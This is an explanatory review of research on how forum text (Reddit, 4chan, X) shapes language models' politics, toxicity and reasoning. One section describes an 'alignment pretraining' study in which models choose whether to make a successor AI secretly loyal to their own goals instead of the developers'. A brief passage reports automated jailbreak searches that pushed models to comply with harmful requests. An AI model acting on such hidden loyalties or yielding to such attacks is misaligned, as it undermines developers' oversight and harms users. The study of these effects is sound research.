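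- True statements and left-leaning statements might share some feature of style, such as fewer uses of "not". To check, they trained a much simpler model that looks only at words and short phrases. It reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three datasets.

Style could therefore account for one dataset, and most of the effect remains unexplained.

The truth-trained models favoured the left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions, and less strongly on LGBTQ+ rights, renewable energy and immigration. They favoured the right-leaning statements on the death penalty and, by a small margin, on taxes.

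One possibility is that some political statements include factual claims on which the evidence supports one side. That is plausible for climate change, where a model that has learned science should give a low score to a denial of warming. It is less plausible for labour unions, where most of the disagreement is about values.

The persona hypothesis suggests another explanation. If the writers who state facts accurately in the pretraining text also tend to express left-leaning views, then rewarding a model for accurate statements could raise the scores of those views too. Ceron and colleagues' source counts make this a little more plausible, since left-leaning documents come more often from established newspapers, and models tend to favour facts that appeared in newspaper style in their training text. The same mechanism would favour conservative views if the most reliable writers in a corpus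 were conservatives. Nobody has tested this, and Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

The test statements are another possible cause. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them and may have expressed the left-leaning side more naturally. Fulay and colleagues found no inappropriate statements in the samples they read, but they couldn't rule out a systematic difference in style.

Whatever the cause, a separate collection of Reddit comments isn't necessary for this lean, since Pythia's training data had none.

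### Whether the lean begins in pretraining

Researchers disagree about how much of a finished assistant's politics comes from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that base models already had the lean. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises other work in which base models were often fairly neutral and became more left-leaning in post-training. Fulay and colleagues cite an earlier study whose base models leaned somewhat to the right at first. These studies used different models and questions. Base models also answer inconsistently, so a weak stance can look like neutrality.

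The strongest case that post-training shapes models' political stances comes from a different kind of political question, about disputes between two countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open models from American, French and Chinese developers. They described incidents such as the shooting down of a military aircraft and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers, which let them distinguish a preference for a country from a preference for the defender or for the first answer.

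The results are in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect given the developer's home country.

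Pretraining data full of Chinese text evidently didn't make Qwen's base model favour China on this test. The other base models were not all so neutral. Bladon and Bent exclude one from their claim because it already had strong preferences, and scores among the rest went as low as −0.73, or odds of about 2 to 1 against China. They also accept that a base model may have preferences that a forced choice between two answers doesn't reveal. A model's attitude to China is also weak evidence of its views on welfare or taxes, since developers may give no instructions on those subjects.

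Stereotypes show nearly the opposite pattern. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 2 and other models through training. It measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one that calls Italians lazy, than to a paired sentence that calls them diligent. OLMo 2's smallest version acquired most of its preference for stereotypes in the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages barely changed the overall score. The stage that most shapes a model's views may therefore depend on the subject, so findings about stereotypes or foreign policy don't establish where its views on taxation come from.

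The same paper comes closest to a direct test of Reddit's influence on social attitudes. Yahia and colleagues ran the stereotype tests on the 1-billion-parameter DataDecide models, including the matched pair trained on Dolma with and without its Reddit posts. A score of 50 means no preference, and higher scores mean more stereotyping.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
| --- | --- | --- |
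| Dolma 1.7 | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.29 | 60.40 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.00 | 59.97 |

Removing Reddit raised one score by 0.12 and lowered the other by 0.57. Both changes are well within each score's margin of error, about 2 points, and smaller than the typical difference between copies of another small model trained on the same text from different random starting points. Filtering for educational pages had a much larger effect on CrowS-Pairs.

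This doesn't quite show that Reddit has no effect. When Reddit was removed, scores for race moved in opposite directions on the two tests, and each version of the corpus had only a single run. Filtering had also already removed short, unpopular and banned Reddit posts from Dolma. Most importantly, preferring a stereotyped sentence is different from supporting a policy, so the result doesn't settle whether Reddit affects a model's political stance.

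### The public argument over tilted sources

The politics of training data became a public issue in June 2025, when Elon Musk said he would use Grok, his company's chatbot, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result. Musk posted the plan on 20 June and complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). According to Business Today (2025), he had also accused existing models of having an ideological "mind virus" and asked users to contribute "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true.

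Some evidence supports critics like Musk. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the open corpora that researchers have checked, several kinds of model lean left, and experiments show that slanted text can shift a model's stances. A developer who trains on whatever the web contains is still making a political choice, even if unintentionally.

Correcting a corpus for political slant may not be the right response. Including equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would not make it accurate, and could add errors on factual matters such as whether the climate is warming. Having one model rewrite the whole corpus would give that model's mistakes, and its owner's judgements, far more influence than any single forum has. It would also remove differences in style that may help a model recognise reliable writers. Ceron and colleagues suggest filtering out heavily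 politicised text and documenting how corpora are made. Feng and colleagues are warier of filtering, because it could exclude some people's views from the models that everyone uses.

Musk's complaint, quoted in The Decoder, that Grok was "parroting legacy media" is about newspapers, which fits the prominence of *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* among the left-leaning sources. The related charge that Reddit tilts models to the left needs more evidence than it has. Supporting it would require showing that the Reddit text in a corpus leans left, that there is enough of it to matter, and that it shifts the model more than the text that would replace it. Feng and colleagues' results bear on the third point, for two models from 2019. Ceron and colleagues' count leaves out Reddit, and the largest developers don't publish their data mixtures.

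An assistant's political answers can also change when its training text stays the same. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee altered Grok's standing instructions to make it ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company confirmed the change and called it unauthorised. A shift in Grok's answers that month would therefore not show an effect of its forum data.

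No study here isolates Reddit's effect on the political stance of a current large model. The size of that effect could depend on how a question is worded, as with the goldfish question. Suppose Reddit supplies 3% of a corpus, and that 80% of the opinions on some policy there are favourable, compared with 60% elsewhere. Including Reddit would then raise the share of favourable answers to a neutral question from 60% to 60.6%, which few tests could detect. If the question used wording 20 times as common on Reddit as elsewhere, the share would rise to about 68%.

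A useful experiment would therefore train several copies of a model at each of a few proportions of Reddit text, then ask them about the same policies in both survey language and ordinary forum language. It would also need to replace the removed Reddit text with politically similar text in one set of models and politically different text in another. Otherwise, if the models' stances changed, researchers could not tell whether the change came from Reddit's politics or from those of the replacement text.

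## Adding 4chan posts to pretraining

Forum text can affect how rude a model is as well as its politics. Few sites contain more abuse than 4chan, where people post anonymously and with little moderation. Its politics board, /pol/, is notorious for racism and misogyny. Developers usually try to keep such text out of their training data. In 2025, researchers added 4chan posts to pretraining data and found that, after some kinds of post-training, their models wrote less toxic text than models trained without the posts.

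### Pages shared on banned subreddits

The training data of early models contained some toxic text, whether or not developers wanted it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined WebText, on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and OpenWebText, an early open copy of it. Both are collections of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers scored every document with Perspective, Google's toxicity rating service, and counted those scoring at least 0.5 out of 1 as toxic. By this measure, 4.3% of WebText and 2.1% of OpenWebText was toxic, although OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive subreddits.

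They then looked up where on Reddit people had shared the links. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3%, came from links on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined, which means it restricted access to them. GPT-2's training data, WebText, included at least 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights. Like the rest of WebText, these were linked pages, not the subreddits' own posts.

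Gehman and colleagues also gave GPT-2 the beginnings of harmless sentences and had it continue each one 25 times. For 48% of the beginnings, at least one continuation was toxic. That share fell to 23% after further training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% after further training on toxic ones. The training text clearly affected how often GPT-2 produced toxic output, but further training on non-toxic text did not eliminate such output.

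### GPT-4chan's score on TruthfulQA

In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. Fortune (2022) put the total at 134.5 million posts. Bots running the model then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board within a few days. Many AI researchers condemned the experiment, and Hugging Face, the site hosting the model, disabled downloads.

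GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In a video, Kilcher said that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

The Gradient (2022) explained why this doesn't follow. On the multiple-choice version, all three models did worse than random guessing, because the wrong answers are myths that are common in training data. GPT-4chan chose the right answer 22.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% for guessing. Fine-tuning may just have made the model forget some myths and answer more randomly. If so, training it on random strings would also have raised its score.

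GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers. But an insult or a change of subject contains no false claim, so it can count as truthful. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model graded the answers, and its training data probably included few answers in the style of 4chan. GPT-4chan may also have learned from a quarrelsome board to reject false premises. Checking how many of the truthful answers were also informative would help distinguish these explanations.

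Kilcher admitted that TruthfulQA had shortcomings, and *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes how he used the result to criticise it. The score is reasonable evidence of a weakness in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that 4chan posts are accurate or that they made the model more reliable.

In the model's documentation, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher (writing as ykilcher) also suggested using the model to detect toxic text. If GPT-4chan gives a sentence a much higher probability than GPT-J does, the sentence is probably toxic. Early experiments with this method looked promising, and it works only because GPT-4chan was trained on a great deal of abuse.

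### Why more examples might make toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of 4chan posts for pretraining. (This team is different from the one that built DCLM and the one that tested contradictory biographies.) Earlier studies had found that post-training often bypasses the part of a model that produces toxic text rather than removing it. Li, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the ability remains anyway, a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity might be easier to control.

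As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations further along that direction indicate more of the concept. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

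where vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the two concepts, each with length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another.

If the directions for insults and for informal language have an overlap of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from insults also moves them 8 units away from informal language, so the model may become stiff as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.2, the same change moves them only 2 units away from informal language.

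To test whether frequency affects entanglement, the researchers trained tiny models with four-dimensional activations on sequences from three simple generators. The models had to represent twelve patterns. Any arrangement of twelve directions in four dimensions has at least one pair that overlaps by 0.43 or more, and in these models the typical entanglement was about 0.8. When one generator supplied very little data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As they added data from that generator, the difference nearly disappeared.

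By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text might represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as a more common concept. Twelve artificial patterns are very different from English, so Li and colleagues also tested the idea on real text.

### Models trained on up to 25% 4chan

The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, so models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

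The models with 0% 4chan data were still trained on some abusive text. C4 contains enough of it that Longpre and colleagues roughly halved toxic output by filtering the corpus further.

To test how well the models represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups and human ratings of their toxicity. They trained one probe for each of each model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18).

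The improvement is small, and the interval seems to reflect differences between heads, not between repeated training runs. But the model trained on 4chan also had more heads with unusually accurate probes. These heads matter most for steering, which changes only the best heads.

Steering leaves the model's parameters alone and changes its activations as it writes. In simplified form,

new activation = old activation − α × v

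where v is the direction of toxicity in a head and α is the strength. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths (4, 8 and 12). They also tried an instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

They tested each version on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web pages, because a model can become less toxic by becoming worse at writing. Lower is better for every number in the table, and each cell gives the clean model first and the model with 10% 4chan second.

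| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
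| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Adding 4chan posts to pretraining made the base model more toxic. But with every method of controlling toxicity, the model trained on the posts became less toxic than the model trained without them. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and larger after preference training and steering.

Strong steering badly damaged the model, raising its loss to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 without steering. The two models should therefore be compared at a similar loss rather than at the same steering strength. On ToxiGen, the 4chan data still helps a great deal, since weak steering of the 10% model gives a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean one, at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage can disappear. The 10% model with medium steering scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and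 the clean model with strong steering scores 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may be why steering worked so much better there. Preference training is better evidence that the posts helped, because it doesn't use the probes and it gave the 4chan model a large advantage on both tests at nearly the same loss.

### How much 4chan is too much

The benefit levelled off at 10% to 15% and then shrank. These are the toxicity scores after preference training:

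| 4chan in the corpus | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of 4chan data by experiment. That share can't simply be carried over to a large model. In a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, a 10% share would require 500 billion tokens of abusive text, far more than 134.5 million 4chan posts contain. The amount needed might not grow with the corpus, but nobody has measured it in a model of that size.

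In an earlier labelling method, researchers put a toxicity score beside each training text and then asked the model for text with a score of zero. This method reached 22.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.71. The 4chan model with weak steering also did better than this on all three measures.

Protection against deliberate attacks is less certain. Li and colleagues used an automated method to search for wording that would make the models comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time for both models.

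Open models also pose a risk, because anyone who downloads one can leave the steering off and use a base model that is more toxic than it would have been without the 4chan posts.

### Polite answers can still be false

The experiment provides little evidence about factual accuracy. Li and colleagues compared models at the same number of training tokens and found that scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The average of eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. The posts seem to have had little effect on school knowledge in models of this size.

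None of these tests targets the conspiracy theories and rumours for which /pol/ is known. A model could learn them from the posts and then learn in post-training to state them politely. Perspective would probably give the polite version a low toxicity score, because it rates rudeness, not truth.

Perspective is an imperfect measure even of rudeness. When Gehman and colleagues rated samples themselves, their ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.83 for web documents but only 0.65 for text written by GPT-2. Such tools also tend to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences that mention minority groups. The ToxiGen prompts are about such groups, so a model's score might fall partly because its outputs mention them less. Having people rate a sample of the outputs would show how much of the improvement was real.

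### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

A related experiment used text about artificial intelligence instead of abusive text. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose similar actions.

They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of the DCLM corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version used the text unchanged. For another, they removed most text about AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the others, they added machine-written articles, stories and papers in which an AI behaved badly or well. When added throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

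Each test question described a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action on questions that had matching documents in the added text. The last column shows results after fine-tuning and preference training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

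| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Bad behaviour added at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
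| Good behaviour added at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |

Good examples also lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions without matching documents. Adding bad examples throughout didn't change the rate on those questions.

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and tested it on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Alignment pretraining also lowered scores on a set of general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes later work on adding such documents between pretraining and post-training. The effects lasted through reinforcement learning in some experiments, but in another they tended to disappear when the developers trained the model to reason.

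### Why both results can hold

In both experiments, base models moved towards the text they had seen. 4chan posts made them more toxic, and stories about harmful AI made them choose harmful actions more often. The experiments can seem to disagree because one paper recommends adding bad text and the other got its best results from good text.

Both studies also found that including bad text throughout pretraining could lead to a better model after post-training. The models trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI ended at 20.9%, compared with 33.5% for those trained on the unchanged corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as Li and colleagues proposed, early exposure may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target.

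Timing seems to matter. The same kind of text left the finished model worse when it was added late, even though the late versions used only about a tenth as much of it. Li and colleagues put 4chan posts in the pretraining corpus and didn't test adding them at the end, so their results give no reason to expect that adding abusive text late would help.

Good examples worked better than bad ones, but many of the good ones described an AI that considered a harmful action and then rejected it. A model could learn from these both to recognise the harmful option and to avoid it. The nearest equivalent on a forum would be threads where other users object to an abusive post. Li and colleagues did not compare 4chan with such threads, which might give the same benefit without making the base model as toxic.

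One result fits less well. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices even after post-training, from 33.5% to 27.7%. Perhaps the ordinary web contains enough stories about dangerous AI to shift a model's predictions, but too few to make the behaviour easy to correct. With only one run per version, the difference could also be chance.

### What happens when developers filter or rewrite

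Whether to filter depends partly on what a developer wants to prevent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text about biological threats kept models from learning the subject, even when someone later tried to teach it to them. A model can't easily recover technical facts it has never seen. Filtering gave less lasting protection against toxicity, which takes little special knowledge, and against compliance with harmful requests.

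Filtering out toxic text can still help when nobody plans to post-train the model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small corpus and trained small models on the rest. The models became significantly less biased and slightly worse at other tasks. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the larger drop in bias came from removing toxic sentences specifically.

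A developer can also rewrite the posts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) took messages and replies from 100,000 /pol/ threads and used a language model to remove the abuse while trying to keep any useful information. The rewritten posts had lower toxicity scores than conversations generated by the same model. In the BabyLM experiment, rewriting toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own biases. If Li and colleagues are right, rewriting also removes the examples from which a model learns to represent toxicity.

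Filters remove harmless text too. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on web pages from Common Crawl and counted the mentions of real people each one removed. They used Wikidata, an open database, to sort the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The table shows four of the filters.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
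| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first two filters target harmful text, and both removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The two quality filters did the reverse. The word list is the one Google used to build C4, so it also shaped the "clean" text in the 4chan experiment.

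Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text make women more underrepresented, but the effect is small. The word list lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. Some of the difference comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train models on the text, so it remains unknown whether losses of this size change how a model writes about women.

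## Training on short, popular posts from X

Adding 4chan posts throughout pretraining barely changed small models' scores on exam questions. Posts from X, formerly Twitter, did much more damage. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of finished assistants on about a million tokens of short, popular posts, and the assistants became worse at reasoning and at finding information in long texts. "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people.

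### Two definitions of junk

Under the engagement definition, a post is junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control posts under this definition have more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 of these reactions.

For the style definition, GPT-4o mini sorted posts into junk and high quality. Its instructions described junk as conspiracy theories, clickbait, adverts, boasts about perfect holidays, and very brief posts without substance, and high-quality posts as accurate, well sourced or thoughtful. GPT-4o mini's labels matched those of three human judges 76% of the time.

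Xing and colleagues matched the junk and control sets at about 1.22 million tokens each. GPT-4o mini tended to rate longer posts higher, so the two definitions of junk overlap on length. Popularity had almost no correlation with either length or GPT-4o mini's ratings.

The control posts for the engagement definition are long and unpopular, but not necessarily of good quality. The paper dates the data to 2010, when Twitter allowed 140 characters, or about 35 tokens of ordinary English. That date is probably wrong, but even the later limit of 280 characters leaves little room for 100 tokens of normal prose, so many of the control posts may be full of links, usernames or symbols. Exact duplicates made up 14% of the control posts, compared with 5% of the junk posts.

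The researchers trained four assistants: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 0.5 billion), and Qwen3 (4 billion). Each made three passes through its posts. This training made the assistants bad at following instructions, so the researchers then fine-tuned them on 5,000 instruction-and-answer examples from the Alpaca dataset. They fine-tuned the original Llama model the same way for a fair comparison.

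### Effects on reasoning and long texts

The table shows Llama 3's scores after training on different proportions of junk. "Reasoning" is accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when the model is prompted to think step by step. "Long texts" is the score on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine details in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

| Share of junk | Reasoning, engagement | Long texts, engagement | Reasoning, style | Long texts, style |
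| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |

The original model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on long texts. Junk chosen by style did clear harm only when it made up the whole training set. Junk chosen by engagement did more harm as its share rose, but at 20% the scores were within a point of the control. The biggest drop, from 86.3 to 22.4, was on a RULER task that involves tracking which variables hold the same value.

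Llama 3 was the most sensitive of the four models. The next table shows how many points lower each model scored after training on only junk posts than after training on only control posts.

| Model | Reasoning, engagement | Reasoning, style | Long texts, engagement | Long texts, style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 8.9 | 18.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
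| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.7 | 0.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Xing and colleagues summarise such differences with Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean with junk − mean with control) / s

Here s is the spread of scores among the models and J is a correction for small samples. The paper calls an effect non-trivial if its size exceeds 0.3. But s mostly reflects how much the four models already differed, so g is a poor guide to whether junk had a consistent effect. The individual drops are more convincing, because all 16 go the same way and junk defined by engagement did more harm in every model.

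They also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the popular short posts. Its ARC-Challenge score without step-by-step reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They report no control run at this size, so further training of any kind could have caused some of that drop.

### Safety and personality scores

To measure safety, the researchers gave the models harmful requests from the AdvBench test and had GPT-4o rate the risk in the replies out of 100. Llama 3 scored 61.4 originally, 68.0 after training on the control posts and 88.8 after training on the popular short posts. When junk was defined by style, the scores were almost identical for high-quality posts (83.8) and junk (84.4).

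The paper contains two sets of results for the engagement mixtures, and they differ widely on safety. With 20% junk, the risk score is 68.6 in one set and 91.6 in the other. The reasoning scores differ by about three points at most, so the safety results are much less reliable.

The personality results have the same problem. Xing and colleagues used TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire modelled on human personality tests. Llama 3's psychopathy score was 2.2 before training, 39.7 after training on the control posts and 75.7 after training on the popular short ones. Its narcissism score was 21.9 with the control posts and 47.0 with the junk. When half the training data was junk, however, its psychopathy score was 57.2 in one set of results and 29.4 in the other. The high psychopathy scores also came only from Llama 3. None of the Qwen models scored above 12.2 after training on popular short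 posts.

### Answers without reasoning

After training on popular short posts, Llama 3 answered 501 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions incorrectly. GPT-4o mini sorted the wrong answers by type of failure. In about 75% of them the model gave no reasoning, and in another 12% it made no plan or didn't finish the one it made. Xing and colleagues call these failures thought-skipping and suggest that a model trained on short, attention-seeking posts learns to reply briefly.

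The other scores fit this explanation. The junk model scored 14.9 points below the control model when asked to think step by step, but only 4.6 points below it without that request. Much of the loss in reasoning may therefore come from the model no longer working through a problem when asked. However, GPT-4o mini sorted only the wrong answers, so it is unclear how often the junk model skipped the reasoning and still got the question right.

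The researchers tried several repairs. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers made it less accurate. When GPT-4o mini supplied the criticism instead, thought-skipping fell to about its original rate after six rounds. But GPT-4o mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so the better answers were partly due to its corrections.

Fine-tuning on 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 5,000 helped more than further training on control posts, but didn't fully restore the model. The model regained about 3 of the 20 points it had lost on reasoning, leaving it 17.3 points below the original, and about 14 of the 23 points it had lost on long texts, leaving it 9 points below.

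Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. Fine-tuning on Alpaca is a weak test of this, because most of its answers are short and few include step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions would be a better test of whether the model can recover its step-by-step reasoning.

### Damage from any further training

One objection is that continued pretraining may harm a finished assistant whatever the text. *IKnow* (2025) tries to prevent one such harm, the loss of instruction-following, by presenting the new text as instructions and responses. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) instead tests training a small set of added parameters on the base model and then attaching them to the assistant. However, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting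 after continued pretraining on specialised text.

To check the objection, Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the same number of tokens from C4's web pages and from randomly chosen posts.

| Further training | Reasoning | Long texts | Safety risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
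| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The objection is about half right for reasoning. Training on ordinary web pages lowered the model's score by 10.6 points, compared with 20 for popular short posts. The web pages did little harm to its performance on long texts, but random posts did a lot.

The learning rate also had a large effect. At ten times the usual rate, the long-text score fell to 40.3 with control posts and 11.6 with junk. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6. Junk was worse at both rates, but the lower rate avoided most of the damage.

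Short posts can also harm a model regardless of their content. If a program joins them end to end for training, the subject changes every 30 tokens or so. Earlier text then rarely helps predict what comes next, and the model may learn to ignore it. That would explain why even random posts, about half of which had 30 tokens or fewer, so badly hurt the model's performance on long texts.

### Popularity as a measure of quality

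To separate the effects of popularity and length, Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 on sets of posts that differed in only one of the two. For popularity, they compared posts with more than 500 reactions to posts with none. The table shows how many points worse the model did after training on the junk set than on the matching control set.

| Definition of junk | Reasoning | Long texts | Safety risk |
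| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 10.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Popular | 16.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| Short and popular | 17.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 |

Popularity harmed reasoning more than shortness did, but it harmed the other two measures less. Length can't explain the effect of popularity, because the paper's counts of posts and tokens imply that popular posts were about 10% longer than posts with no reactions. The model also scored lower on reasoning after training on popular posts (54.1) than after training on random posts (66.8), only about 3% of which were that popular.

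It is unclear why popular posts make worse training data. Some may make sense only with a picture or news that the model isn't given. Xing and colleagues point out that others spread because their author is famous. The short, popular posts were also angrier and more negative than the control posts, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the damage.

If the result holds, a developer who selects posts from X by likes and shares will get worse training text than one who selects at random. Some systems do treat engagement as a sign of quality. *RLNVR* (2025) describes one that rewards posts according to

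score = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

Under this formula, 100 replies objecting to a false claim raise its score by 400. That may be acceptable for writing posts that spread, but not for finding text worth learning from.

The DCLM classifier learned partly from popular answers on Reddit's ELI5 forum and improved models' scores, which seems to contradict this. But unlike viral posts, ELI5 answers are usually at least a paragraph long and written to explain something. Their voters have chosen to read a thread and can compare several answers to the same question, whereas reactions to a post on X depend heavily on how many followers its author has. Another difference is that DCLM's developers used the answers to choose web pages, while Xing and colleagues trained models on the posts themselves.

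Votes on question-and-answer sites are also an imperfect guide to quality. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, examined 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer by votes only against other answers to the same question, so that answers to popular questions had no advantage. A language model then scored a sample of the answers for reasoning, emotional appeal and memorable wording. Higher-voted answers tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording, and slightly less explicit reasoning. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and a correct answer may need little argument. Still, the ELI5 examples may have succeeded more because of the subreddit's purpose than because of its votes.

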